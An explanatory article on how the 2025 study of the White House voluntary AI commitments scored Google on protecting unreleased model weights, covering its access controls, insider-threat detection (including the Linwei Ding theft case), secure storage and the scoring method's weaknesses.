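# Google's score on model-weight security in the 2025 study of the White House AI commitments

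## The pledge on model weights and how the study scored Google

In July 2023, Google and six other AI companies made eight voluntary promises to the White House about the safety, security and trustworthiness of their AI systems. One was to protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, against outside attackers and misuse by the companies' own staff. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored Google and 15 other companies on what each had published about keeping its promises. Google came third overall and received one point out of three, or 33%, on model weights.

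### Model weights and why theft matters

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that combines them with a user's input to produce an output. Training is the slow, expensive process of adjusting the weights until the outputs are good. Most of the money and computing time spent on a model goes into producing its weights, which are stored in one or more files. Copying those files costs almost nothing, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model without repeating the training. The White House fact sheet *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called weights "the most essential part of an AI system" and said that companies should release them only intentionally and after considering the security risks.

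While a company keeps a model's weights on its own servers, other people can use the model only through the company's service. The company can refuse requests, watch for misuse, close accounts or withdraw the model. None of these controls apply to a stolen copy. The thief can also train the copy further, and a fairly small amount of extra training can remove a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. The company cannot take the copy back, so the thief keeps the model's commercial value and any dangerous capabilities it has.

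A model's weights can be "unreleased" even when the public can use the model. Google offers Gemini, its main family of models, as a chatbot and a paid service, but keeps the weights to itself. Meta, by contrast, lets anyone download the weights of its Llama models, so there is little left to steal.

### The third commitment

The White House announced the commitments on 21 July 2023. *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023), a notice from the American National Standards Institute, lists the seven companies that signed that day: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more signed in September 2023 (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI), and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments carry no penalties, and the companies intend them to last until regulations on substantially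 the same issues come into force.

Model weights are the subject of the third commitment. Its official text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), a short document setting out all eight. The heading commits signers to invest in "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" for proprietary and unreleased weights, and the paragraph below it begins with a general principle: companies will treat the unreleased weights of models in scope as core intellectual property. Three specific duties follow:

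- The company limits access to the weights "to those whose job function requires it".
- It sets up a "robust insider threat detection program", meaning monitoring that should notice employees or contractors who misuse their access. This program has to be consistent with the protection that the company gives its most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets.
- It stores and works with the weights in "an appropriately secure environment", so as to reduce the risk of a release that nobody authorised.

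The pledge on model weights covers threats from insiders as well as hackers. It includes a limit on access and the monitoring of insiders, and an employee with legitimate access may be able to steal the weights without hacking. On the day of the announcement, the technology news site SiliconANGLE (2023) presented this part of the initiative as protection against hackers.

The duties also vary in how well anyone could check them. Someone with a list of the people who have access, and their jobs, could tell whether the access limit held. The standard for insider threat detection depends on how well a company protects its trade secrets, so a company that guarded those badly could meet it by guarding its weights equally badly. The standard is presumably demanding for a company like Google, which has decades of valuable secrets to protect. The text doesn't define "appropriately secure" or specify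 which attackers the environment should be able to stop. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, made the broader complaint that the commitments "leave many details to be decided".

Where the July 2023 commitments mention particular models, they cover only generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House listed examples of that frontier: GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2. Read literally, the pledge on weights therefore did not cover PaLM 2, Google's leading model at the time, but only more powerful models that came later. The document does not explain how to decide whether one model is "overall more powerful" than another.

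Google signed the July text, in which the comparison was with the whole industry. For the companies that signed in September, the White House changed the wording to a comparison with the signer's own most advanced model.

### How the study worked

Jennifer Wang of Brown University, Kayla Huang of Harvard, and Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford wrote the study. They thought nobody could score the commitments as the White House had written them, because the text gives no test for whether a company has done enough. They therefore broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on an excerpt from the official wording and worth 1 or 0. Three of the indicators cover model weights, one for each of the duties listed above. Scoring 16 companies on all 30 indicators required 480 separate decisions.

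The rule that matters most for Google is that Wang and colleagues accepted only information that a company had deliberately published, excluding leaks, press reports and outside analysis. A company scored 1 on an indicator if their search found company documents sufficient to show that it had met the indicator. It scored 0 if the search found no relevant document or found one that fell short. A company that protects its weights very well but publishes nothing about it therefore gets 0.

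The authors acknowledge that only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, obliges companies to publish anything, so a company may be keeping its commitment on weights without public evidence of it. They also grant that a company may have security reasons not to disclose how it guards weights or monitors for insider threats. They defend the scoring rule by noting that the companies made these promises in public and have spoken in favour of transparency. They also consider it fair because each company controls its own score by choosing what to publish. They add that companies could probably disclose somewhat more without harming themselves, and for weights they cite the fact that at least one company met each of the three indicators.

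Companies also earned no point for an assurance without evidence. Google was one of eight companies that had published some account of how they were carrying out the commitments, but Wang and colleagues found that such accounts were often too general and lacked proof. For example, they quote a company's statement that it was "prioritizing cybersecurity safeguards" for its unreleased models.

For each company, the authors first collected the main documents on its generative AI, such as blog posts, technical reports, model cards (short published descriptions of a model), product policies and safety frameworks. They then used a script to put a standard question to Perplexity, an AI search service, for every pair of company and indicator. The question asked what the company had done since the beginning of 2023 that might fit the indicator, and requested links. The authors read the linked pages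 for relevance, and they describe Perplexity as a supplement to their manual search. They counted only what companies had published by 31 December 2024. They reviewed hundreds of documents but do not regard the collection as exhaustive, partly because companies take pages down or put important ones several layers deep in their websites.

Two of the authors then scored all 480 pairs independently, giving a source and a quotation for every score. They agreed on about three-quarters of the pairs, and all four authors discussed the rest until they settled on a final score for each. The scorers developed the written criteria as they worked, tightening the tests when they disagreed.

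For indicators that depend on a particular model, the authors scored one flagship model per company, the one they judged most prominent or most capable. For Google, they chose Gemini 1.0. They acknowledge that the commitments may also cover other models.

### Google's three results

The full version of the study has a table for each company, with a short reason for every decision. For Google and model weights it comes to this:

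| Indicator | Score | Reason given by the authors |
|---|---|---|
| Secure environment for the weights | 0 | Google gives no information about weight security in the training of Gemini models |
| Insider threat detection | 0 | No clear indication that Google has such detection in relation to Gemini |
| Access restricted to relevant staff | 1 | Google uses access controls so that only necessary personnel have access, for business purposes |

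Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 Google document for the point they gave Google on access. They cite nothing for the two zeros, explaining both times that they could not find evidence about Gemini. Neither zero is based on a document describing a Google practice that they judged inadequate, or on evidence of a security lapse.

To put Google's score in context, the next table lists the six companies with the highest overall scores. The totals come from the conference version of the study, and the individual decisions come from the company tables and the discussion of the results.

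| Company | Secure environment | Insider threat detection | Restricted access | Model weights | All 30 indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 | 0 | 1 | 67% | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 | 67% | 80.0% |
| Google | 0 | 0 | 1 | 33% | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | 1 | 0 | 1 | 67% | 73.3% |
| Amazon | 1 | 0 | 0 | 33% | 66.7% |
| Meta | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 66.7% |

With only three indicators, a company can score 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, and Google is one indicator behind the leaders. If the authors had found one adequate document about a secure environment for Gemini's weights, Google would have earned the same points as OpenAI and Microsoft on this commitment. No company got all three points. Only Anthropic got the point for insider threat detection, and it missed the point for restricted access, which Google got.

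Amazon also scored 33%, but its result is the reverse of Google's. It earned its point by describing how it secures weights on its cloud service, and the authors found no evidence that it restricts access to the staff who need it. Meta's 0% is harder to interpret because the commitment covers only unreleased weights, and Meta gives away the weights of Llama 3.3, its flagship model in the study.

Google's score of 33% is better than most of the 16 companies' scores. Wang and colleagues list 11 companies with no points at all for model weights, and their headline average for this commitment is 17%, although they do not report that average consistently. Google's result stands out because it did much better in the rest of the study. It earned 23 of the 30 points overall (the 76.7% in the table), which is the third-highest total. Without the three indicators on weights, its score is 22 of 27,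 or 81%. Two of the seven points it missed were for model weights. The other five were for the range of risks covered in its adversarial testing, information sharing with government, setting up a new bounty or contest for finding flaws, publishing the results of adversarial tests, and helping citizens to understand AI.

The study's two versions give different overall totals for Google. The abridged paper, published in October 2025 in the proceedings of a conference on AI, ethics and society, gives 76.7%. The text of the longer preprint gives 80.0%, which would be 24 points, and places Google fourth, behind OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft at 83.3% each. But the preprint's own tables show 23 points for Google, or 76.7%, and 24 for Anthropic, or 80.0%. Both counts match the conference paper, so the preprint's 80.0% for Google looks like a slip or a leftover from an earlier tally. The discrepancy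 doesn't affect the model-weight scores, which are two zeros and one point in both versions.

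## Staff access and insider threats: one point given, one withheld

Google received its one point on model weights for restricting which staff can access them. To earn this point, a company must give access only to authorised staff who need the weights for their role, and the control must be specific to model weights. Restricting access to data and code does not count, because Wang and colleagues treat those as different assets.

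As evidence for Google, the study cites "Google 2024", which matches two entries in its reference list. One is the prohibited use policy for Gemma, a family of smaller models whose weights Google gives away. That policy restricts what users may do with the models and doesn't cover Google's staff. The other is a security document, *How Google protects its production services*, which Google last updated in June 2024. This is almost certainly the source, because it covers staff access and its phrase "legitimate business purposes" is close to the study's reason for giving the point.

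### What the cited document describes

In the document, Google explains how it limits what its own employees can do to the live services in its data centres. Each service runs under a "production role", an identity that owns data and runs programs. Members of a role can read, change or delete its data and run code with its authority. Google wants as few people as possible to have that power, and it calls its set of controls for this No Persons, or NoPe. Where the controls apply in full, an engineer who needs to work on a service goes through these steps:

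1. The engineer starts with no access, and is at most eligible to ask for it.
2. For ordinary work the engineer uses a "safe proxy", a tool that accepts only a fixed set of commands. Harmless commands, such as listing how much capacity a service is using, can run at once. Risky ones, such as deleting files, need approval from a second authorised person.
3. If the proxy is not enough, the engineer asks for temporary membership of the role and gives a business reason. For sufficiently sensitive services, the reason has to refer to an emergency in progress.
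4. Another authorised employee checks the request and approves or refuses it.
5. Approved membership expires, typically in less than a day. Google monitors what the engineer does with it, and for the most sensitive roles someone reviews every case by hand afterwards.

Other controls block ways around these steps. Most staff cannot open a command line on a production machine. The few teams that can must get a second person's approval, except when Google is locked out of its own systems. For that case, Google keeps special keys offline and logs the whole session. Google also checks that colleagues have reviewed software before it runs in production, and keeps sensitive programs off machines that run less trusted ones.

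This is a detailed account of working mechanisms, unlike the bare assurances that the study rejected elsewhere. But Google does not mention model weights, Gemini or AI anywhere in it, or claim that every service has the full set of controls. Google applies the highest levels to its most critical services and to "many other" ones, and accepts that individual services may take longer to adopt the latest recommendations. A reader cannot tell which group includes the systems that hold Gemini's weights.

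The document is also mainly about the engineers who keep services running. Researchers who train and test a model probably have more reason to handle its unreleased weights, but Google does not explain in it how those researchers get access.

### Whether the access point stands

The authors' reasons for other companies show how strictly they applied the test:

| Company | Score | What the authors found |
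|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 | A service that manages internal access to sensitive resources, including model weights |
| Microsoft | 1 | Identity and access controls on its AI technology, with logs of access requests |
| Google | 1 | Access controls that admit only necessary staff, for business purposes |
| Anthropic | 0 | Access management tools, but no specific indication that they restrict access to weights |
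| Cohere | 0 | Limits on access to cloud infrastructure and other sensitive tools |
| Inflection | 0 | Limits on access to data and code, but not to weights specifically |

Of the three companies in the table with a point, only OpenAI has evidence that mentions weights. Cohere's case is the closest to Google's, but Cohere did not get the point. It had published a statement that it gives access to "authorized employees who require it for their role", which is almost exactly what the criterion requires for staff. Wang and colleagues refused the point because securing cloud infrastructure is not the same as securing weights. That objection applies equally to Google's document, which is entirely about infrastructure. Anthropic arguably had a better claim than Google, since its access tools at least appear in a policy about the safety and security of its AI models.

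Microsoft's point helps Google's case somewhat, because it suggests that the authors did not always require the word "weights". But a company's "AI technology" presumably includes its models, while "production services" could mean Gmail or Maps. Microsoft's evidence has a different weakness, which is that the authors' summary of it does not show that Microsoft limits access to people who need it for their jobs.

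The best argument for keeping Google's point is that the White House pledge commits companies to limiting access to weights to people whose jobs require it, without requiring a separate control for weights. Google runs Gemini on its own machines, so copies of the weights have to be there, and strict rules about who can access production data should protect those copies too. Google also explains how its controls work, whereas the statement quoted from Cohere is a single sentence.

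This is a reasonable argument about Google's security, but it does not justify the score. Cohere could make the same argument about weights on its cloud infrastructure, and lack of detail was not the authors' reason for denying Cohere the point. Under the criterion as written and as applied to Cohere, Anthropic and Inflection, Google should have received 0 on this document. Other evidence might have supported the point. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, its May 2024 policy on dangerous AI capabilities, discusses restricting access to weights, but the authors did not cite it here. Without the point, Google would have scored 0% on model weights.

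The document makes it fairly likely that Google restricts access to the production copies of Gemini's weights, but it is much weaker evidence about the copies that researchers use.

### Insider threat detection

Limiting access does not prevent theft by someone who needs the weights for their job, so the pledge also calls for "robust" insider threat detection, on a par with the company's protection of its trade secrets.

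Under the study's criterion, a company earns the point if it runs insider threat detection that covers its models or AI services. This is easier to meet than the pledge because it drops the word "robust" and the comparison with trade secrets, though it also requires the company to connect the programme to AI. The study gave Google zero because it found no clear indication of such detection "in relation to Gemini", although the criterion would accept evidence about any of Google's models or AI services.

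A company could keep the promise through a company-wide programme. The pledge was to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property, and the obvious way for a large company to do that is to bring them under the programme that already protects its other secrets. The wording doesn't require a separate one. However, the programme would have to cover the weights in practice. Software that detects an employee uploading documents to a personal account may not detect someone copying a model from a training cluster. So it was fair to look for a link to AI when scoring this point, even though the pledge did not require companies to publish one.

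The scoring was also consistent across companies. Microsoft got 0 because it had not described insider threat detection in relation to its Phi models or its AI services, and Amazon got 0 because the authors found nothing specific to its Nova models. Salesforce got 0 even though it provides insider threat detection to its customers. Meta had stated only an intention. Anthropic was the only company to earn the point on its evidence, because its policy indicated that an insider risk programme existed. That was a low bar, and a similar sentence from Google about Gemini would presumably have earned the point.

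Google had published a fair amount about insider risk before the cut-off of 31 December 2024, though not about Gemini. In a December 2019 blog post, Google (2019) explained that insider risk includes outsiders who have taken over an employee's account. The post introduced Binary Authorization for Borg, which checks that colleagues have reviewed software before it runs on Borg, the system that manages Google's clusters of machines. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, describes the check in more detail, including its use for all services on Borg. This preventive control makes it hard for one employee to slip harmful code into a service, but it would not reveal that an employee was copying files.

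The June 2024 document on production services does cover detection. Google writes that it continuously monitors temporary access grants across the company, and what people do while they hold them, to detect possible compromises. It also logs the commands staff run on its machines and feeds them into systems that look for malicious behaviour. Google concedes that such detection is "inherently reactive and vulnerable to evasion". An undated Google white paper on privileged access in its cloud business also has sections on threat detection and incident investigation, but it is about access to customers' data.

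The two scores are hard to reconcile. The authors gave Google the access point based on a general document that does not mention Gemini. They withheld the detection point for lack of evidence about Gemini, although the same document describes monitoring for insider abuse in equally general terms. Google should have neither point if the evidence has to be about AI models. If company-wide controls are enough, it keeps the access point and has a decent claim to the detection point, although monitoring access grants is only part of what an insider threat programme would normally do.

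After the cut-off, a much fuller account of how Google monitors its employees became public. It came from federal prosecutors.

### The Linwei Ding case

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the software that runs the chips in its AI data centres. Prosecutors charged Ding with stealing trade secrets in March 2024 and expanded the charges in February 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) describes Google's security measures. Google logged employees' network activity, including file transfers to services such as Google Drive and Dropbox, and had a system to catch certain data transfers out of its network. It collected login addresses and door-badge records in a database, which software and human analysts checked for signs of malicious activity. If someone's account connected from one place while their badge opened a door in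 another, the security team would get an "Impossible Location Signal".

Trade-secret law protects only information that its owner took reasonable measures to keep secret, so the prosecutors had a reason to present Google's measures favourably. The indictment is still good evidence that Google had an insider threat programme that covered secrets about AI infrastructure.

Google also restricted access to these secrets to employees whose duties related to them, including Ding. According to prosecutors, Ding copied material from Google's files into the Apple Notes application on a company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded those to a personal Google Cloud account. This method helped Ding avoid immediate detection. The uploads began on 21 May 2022 and continued periodically until 2 May 2023, by which time Ding had taken more than 1,000 files. During that period, a Chinese start-up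 offered Ding the job of chief technology officer, and by the end of May 2023 Ding had founded another company in China.

Google did not notice any of Ding's uploads until December 2023. On 2 December, while in China, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account, and Google detected this within six days. Ding told an investigator that the files were meant as evidence of work done at Google, and signed a statement that no copies remained. Ding did not mention the earlier uploads, which Google had not yet found. On about 29 December, after Ding had resigned, Google learned that Ding had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of a start-up. It then cut off Ding's network access, searched the activity logs and discovered the earlier uploads. Camera footage showed that a colleague had been scanning Ding's badge at the office while Ding was in China.

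A jury convicted Ding on 29 January 2026 of seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, as the U.S. Department of Justice announced in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. In August 2026 the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that the thefts would benefit the Chinese government. The Standard's *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* reported that Chhabria upheld the theft convictions. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to a year less one day in prison and two years of supervised release. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reported restitution of nearly $190,000 and a fine of $2,500.

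Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that in October 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to Ding.

The stolen secrets that the Justice Department described covered the design of Google's AI chips, the machines and networking hardware around them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. They did not include model weights. Prosecutors counted 105 of the stolen documents as trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*. Pasting material into a notes application would not have worked for a large model's weights, and moving files of that size out of the network would probably be easier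 to spot.

The case is still relevant to how well Google detects insider theft. Google discovered the uploads more than 19 months after they began, although it already had the logs that revealed them. It reviewed those logs only after learning about the start-up. Its monitoring recorded the theft but did not flag it, which is a poor result for a programme protecting some of the company's most valuable secrets. If Google gave its weights only the same protection, it might meet the pledge's trade-secret standard but still fall short of "robust".

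However, all the uploads that Google missed took place before it signed the pledge in July 2023, so they are limited evidence about whether it kept the pledge. It caught the later ones within a week, and it may have improved its monitoring since.

The study considered none of this. The original charges were public nine months before the cut-off, but Wang and colleagues excluded court records and all other outside evidence. Including the indictment might have raised Google's score. The indicator measures whether a company has insider threat detection related to its models or AI services, not whether the detection works, and the indictment is better evidence of such a programme at Google than anything Google had published.

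## Secure storage of the weights: the other point withheld

Google's other zero on model weights is for the pledge to store and work with them in "an appropriately secure environment". Wang and colleagues explain the score in one line, saying that "No information is given" about weight security in the training of Gemini models, and they cite no source. Google had published several relevant documents by the end of 2024. Most of their content is too general to earn the point, but one has a whole section on securing model weights.

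### The criterion and who met it

A company earns this point if it has security controls that specifically protect its model weights. General good practice in cloud security or cybersecurity does not count. This test is narrower than the White House pledge, which a company could presumably keep by storing its weights on a very well defended general-purpose system. The narrower test makes sense for scoring, since almost any large technology company can publish a page about its general security.

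The reasons that the authors gave for other companies show where they drew the line:

| Company | Score | What the authors found |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 | Secure research environments dedicated to model security, including the protection of weights |
| Anthropic | 1 | Two-party controls and other measures, with the specific aim of protecting weights |
| Microsoft | 1 | Security controls specific to models |
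| Amazon | 1 | An account of its security practices for weights on AWS, its cloud service |
| Cohere | 0 | Use of SOC 2, a general audit standard for data security, with nothing specific to weights |
| IBM and Nvidia | 0 | Security services for clients, with no clear disclosure that they use them in training their own models |
| Meta | 0 | No specific indication of security practices for the weights of its Llama models |
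| Google | 0 | No information about weight security in training Gemini |

Two-party control means that nobody can carry out a sensitive action without a second person's approval. The authors gave Anthropic the point although it was still putting its controls in place when it described them. They also gave Microsoft the point based on an update it wrote for the UK AI Safety Summit in 2023, although its flagship model in the study, Phi-4, came out in 2024.

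Amazon's point seems slightly inconsistent with the zeros for IBM and Nvidia. The evidence for it is a post called *A Secure Approach to Generative AI with AWS*, and AWS is a service Amazon sells. The authors' summary does not show that Amazon trains its own models under the same protection, which is what they wanted to know about IBM and Nvidia.

### What Google had published by the end of 2024

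The obvious place to look is Google's *Fulfilling the Voluntary Industry Commitments on AI*, an undated progress report evidently written in the second half of 2023. Wang and colleagues cited it for other indicators. They also quoted its line about "prioritizing cybersecurity safeguards" as an example of an assurance without proof, though they did not name Google.

Google reports there on the third and fourth commitments together, and two of the items are relevant to weight security. Google says it has launched "a general framework" for developing and deploying AI systems securely, and that it is working on company-wide rules and controls to protect the "provenance, confidentiality, and integrity" of its models.

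Only confidentiality concerns theft. Provenance and integrity concern where a model came from and whether anyone has altered it. They belong to Google's work on the AI software supply chain, which is mainly meant to stop attackers from inserting a tampered model or code into a product. This work is worthwhile, but it would not stop someone from copying a genuine model. Google was still developing the controls and gave no details of them, so this item describes a plan. Anthropic's controls were also unfinished, but Anthropic named them.

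The most relevant document came out in October 2023. The British government had asked leading AI companies to describe their safety policies before its AI Safety Summit. Google DeepMind (2023), the Google division that develops Gemini, responded with an update that includes a section headed "Security Controls including Securing Model Weights". In that section it gives the following account:

- Google DeepMind develops, trains and stores its models "within Google's infrastructure", with support from central security teams.
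- A detection and response team monitors all of Google's products, services and infrastructure around the clock, and a dedicated team deals with insider threats and abuse.
- Several red teams, which play the part of attackers, look for security failures in Google's products, services and infrastructure.
- Engineers with expertise in machine learning design remedies for weaknesses in models that lie outside the software code, such as poor access controls.

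Google already follows these practices, and the first clearly concerns security in the training of its models. But Google DeepMind uses the word "weights" only in the section's heading. The monitoring and the red teams cover everything Google runs, so a strict scorer could dismiss them as general cybersecurity.

Google DeepMind does address the theft of weights elsewhere in the update. It writes that it is building on its existing measures "to harden guardrails against potential exfiltration of model weights", meaning their unauthorized removal from the company's systems. It gives this as an example of the precautions it was exploring for future frontier models and does not describe any of the guardrails, so the passage shows at most work in progress.

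The update also mentions the Secure AI Framework (SAIF), which is the "general framework" referred to in the progress report. Google DeepMind calls it "a conceptual approach to security for AI systems" in the public and private sectors. Google introduced SAIF to help organisations secure their AI, so in 2023 it was advice to others and poor evidence of how Google stored its own weights.

Wang and colleagues do not cite the summit update in their table for Google. This looks like an oversight, because they used the updates that Microsoft and Meta had prepared for the same summit, and the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* listed Google DeepMind first among the six companies that had published their policies. Google's update is older than Gemini 1.0, the model on which Wang and colleagues scored the company, but they used Microsoft's update even though it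 was older than Phi-4.

The omission probably did not change the score for secure storage. The zero is defensible because Google had described either general security, which the criterion excludes, or unfinished work, which it arguably excludes too. However, the stated reason is wrong unless the word "Gemini" is required, which would be a stricter test than Microsoft faced. It would have been more accurate to say that Google describes the security of the infrastructure that holds its models, but no controls specific to weights.

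The update matters more for the insider threat point. Google DeepMind had mentioned a dedicated insider threat team in an answer about securing model weights. That answer connects the team to AI models at least as closely as the policy that earned Anthropic the point does, so by that standard Google should have received the point too.

### The first Frontier Safety Framework and RAND's security levels

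Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, well before the cut-off. The Framework identifies "critical capability levels", abilities that could make a model severely dangerous unless the developer takes precautions, including securing the weights.

The first version set out several security tiers. *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious*, a critical review, says the tiers mostly concerned which developers could access the weights. It complains that at every tier except the highest, some people could do so without anyone else's approval. It also says Google DeepMind deserved little credit for discussing plans without committing to them. This lack of commitment is a fair reason not to award the secure-storage point based on the first version, since a list of measures for future models does not show which ones protect Gemini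 now.

Even so, the authors should have considered it. They cited the Framework's announcement only as an example of Google's AI safety research, but they treated Anthropic's equivalent policy as evidence about weight security. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, lists "Model Weight Security" as one of the themes all three share.

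Google DeepMind matched its tiers to the five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), published by the research organisation RAND. Each level is defined by the kind of attacker that a system at that level should probably be able to stop. Google DeepMind has since replaced its tiers with RAND's levels, plus an extra one that it calls "Security Level 2+". The right-hand column of the table shows where version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends each level.

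| Level | Attackers it should stop | Models for which Google DeepMind recommends it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | None |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort or attacking indiscriminately | None, but it is the baseline for 2+ |
| 2+ | As level 2, with added protection against insiders and well-resourced groups other than states | Models that could add severe harm through weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or manipulation |
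| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Models that have substantially accelerated progress in AI |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies | Models that can fully replace any Google team working on AI capabilities, at similar cost |
| 5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations | None |

One reason Google DeepMind gives for not recommending a higher level is that it would cost more and slow research down. For models that greatly help cyberattackers, it recommends only level 2+, which is not designed to stop states, though it accepts that well-resourced states might want to steal such models. It argues that automated defences and social adaptation would limit the damage from a theft. Someone who doubts that defenders would adapt in time should find 2+ too low.

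Google DeepMind's levels are also looser than the RAND levels they are based on. RAND described the attackers and listed concrete measures for each level. Google DeepMind adopts RAND's goals and principles but not those measures, and notes that RAND did not intend the list as a compliance standard. For its own level 2+, it gives examples of what the extra measures "may include", such as background checks, a dedicated insider risk team and round-the-clock incident response. The examples don't include preventing anyone from accessing the weights alone until level 3. Anthropic was already introducing such two-party controls in 2023.

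### Revisions after the cut-off

Google DeepMind has revised the Framework three times since the study's cut-off. The first revision, version 2.0, came five weeks later. In it, Google DeepMind (2025) recommended a security level for each critical capability level, so readers could see how much protection it thought each dangerous capability needed.

Version 3.0 followed in September 2025. In the announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that its standard approach to developing models includes applying security measures before a model reaches any of the thresholds. The statement describes current practice but does not identify the measures.

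Google DeepMind raised the recommended security for the three kinds of misuse to level 2+ in version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework (17 April 2026). This was still the latest version on its list at the end of July 2026. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, treats the higher standard as an improvement but finds that the Framework "still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability".

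The rules for approving a model support that criticism. Google can approve a model that reaches one of the thresholds if it has applied the recommended level of security to the weights, or if it otherwise judges the security adequate, for instance because it matches what other companies apply to similar models. Google could therefore meet the second condition with poor security if the rest of the industry's security were equally poor. Google DeepMind defends this flexibility by arguing that strong security at one company does little good when equally capable models are easy to steal elsewhere.

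Google DeepMind does not state in version 3.1 which security level it has reached for Gemini or any other model. It writes that its overall security "may commonly exceed the baseline levels recommended here". That could mean that Gemini's weights already have level 2+ protection or better, but Google makes no commitment there that an outsider could check.

### What Google discloses now

Since January 2026, California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, has also given Google a legal reason to publish information about how it secures weights. The law requires large developers to publish a framework describing their approach to several safety matters, including securing unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. Developers must follow the framework they publish, but they can redact details to protect their security or trade secrets.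 The law does not set a minimum level of protection.

Anthropic and OpenAI have separate frameworks for complying with the law, but Google does not, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Google's Frontier Safety Framework presumably has to serve that purpose. In it, Google DeepMind describes the threat as "exfiltration or unauthorized modification" of weights, which is close to the law's wording.

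The current Framework describes more of Google's own practice than the 2023 documents did. Google DeepMind defines security mitigations as measures "we implement" to prevent unauthorised people from taking or altering weights. It claims to implement "state-of-the-art" mitigations, using SAIF and the security infrastructure that Google's other services share. Google tests that infrastructure by trying to break into it. A passage on employees who might misuse a dangerous model also mentions background checks and access restrictions among Google DeepMind's existing controls.

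Google therefore now uses SAIF in describing its own security, as well as in advising others. But the framework's six elements, which include "strong security foundations", detection and response, and automated defences, are broad headings that would suit almost any AI system. A reader cannot learn from them how Google stores a training copy of Gemini or how many people can open it.

Google also publishes safety reports on individual models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and Google DeepMind directs readers to them for its evaluation results and plans for reducing risks. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has a chapter called "Safety and Security Mitigations", with sections on model training, safeguards while the model is running, monitoring and account enforcement after launch, AI control, and a trusted access programme. None of the section headings mentions weights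 or their storage.

Google would probably earn the secure-storage point if it were scored again on the April 2026 Framework. Google DeepMind now states that it has measures in force, connects them to weights, and applies the Framework to its frontier models, which include Gemini. The study's summary of Microsoft's evidence, that it "implements model-specific security controls", contains no more detail than that. A strict scorer could still refuse the point, because the means Google claims to use are SAIF and its shared infrastructure, and most of the weight-specific measures appear only as examples of what a security level may include. Google could settle the matter by confirming that a named control, such as two-party approval, protects Gemini's weights today, which probably wouldn't help a thief.

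## Objections to the scoring method

Wang and colleagues concede two of the method's main weaknesses: it treats a lack of disclosure as failure, and it scores security only as a yes or a no. Comparing their tables with each other reveals more weaknesses. Some of these could change Google's score, while others affect only the averages it is compared with.

### Silence scored as failure

Google loses a point wherever it has published too little, although it never promised to publish anything about its weights. Wang and colleagues accept this objection. They also accept that disclosure can weaken security, since a dishonest employee could use a description of the monitoring to avoid it. They think a company might have security reasons to keep two practices quiet, securing weights and detecting insider threats. Those are the two on which Google scored 0.

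The study replies that companies could safely disclose more because at least one company met each indicator. One of those companies is Palantir, which sells data-analysis software and has all three points by default, without having disclosed anything to earn them. The reply still works without Palantir, since Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI cover all three indicators between them, but only Anthropic met the one for insider threat detection. No company earned all three points through disclosure, so the results do not show that a company can safely publish all three kinds of information together. They also do not prove that Anthropic's disclosure was harmless.

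Anthropic had to reveal only that it had an insider risk programme, which any competent thief would already assume. Secrecy is an especially weak excuse for Google, because it had already described its controls on production systems in much more detail.

Google's later answers to a different group of researchers also suggest that secrecy was not the main obstacle. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* gives Google's answers about Gemini 2.5 Pro for the December 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI developers on what they disclose. Google withheld details of its training data, saying they could help attackers corrupt the data or extract private information from it. It also withheld the amount of computing power used in training, partly for security reasons. But it described in general terms how it prevents theft of the weights.

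Another way to test the silence rule is to ask the companies directly. In December 2024, the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, asked signatories what they had done about each numbered commitment. Schrantz (2025) replied for Amazon, describing how the company protects customers' data but not how it protects model weights. Michael Appel replied for Google on 17 January 2025, just after the study's cut-off.

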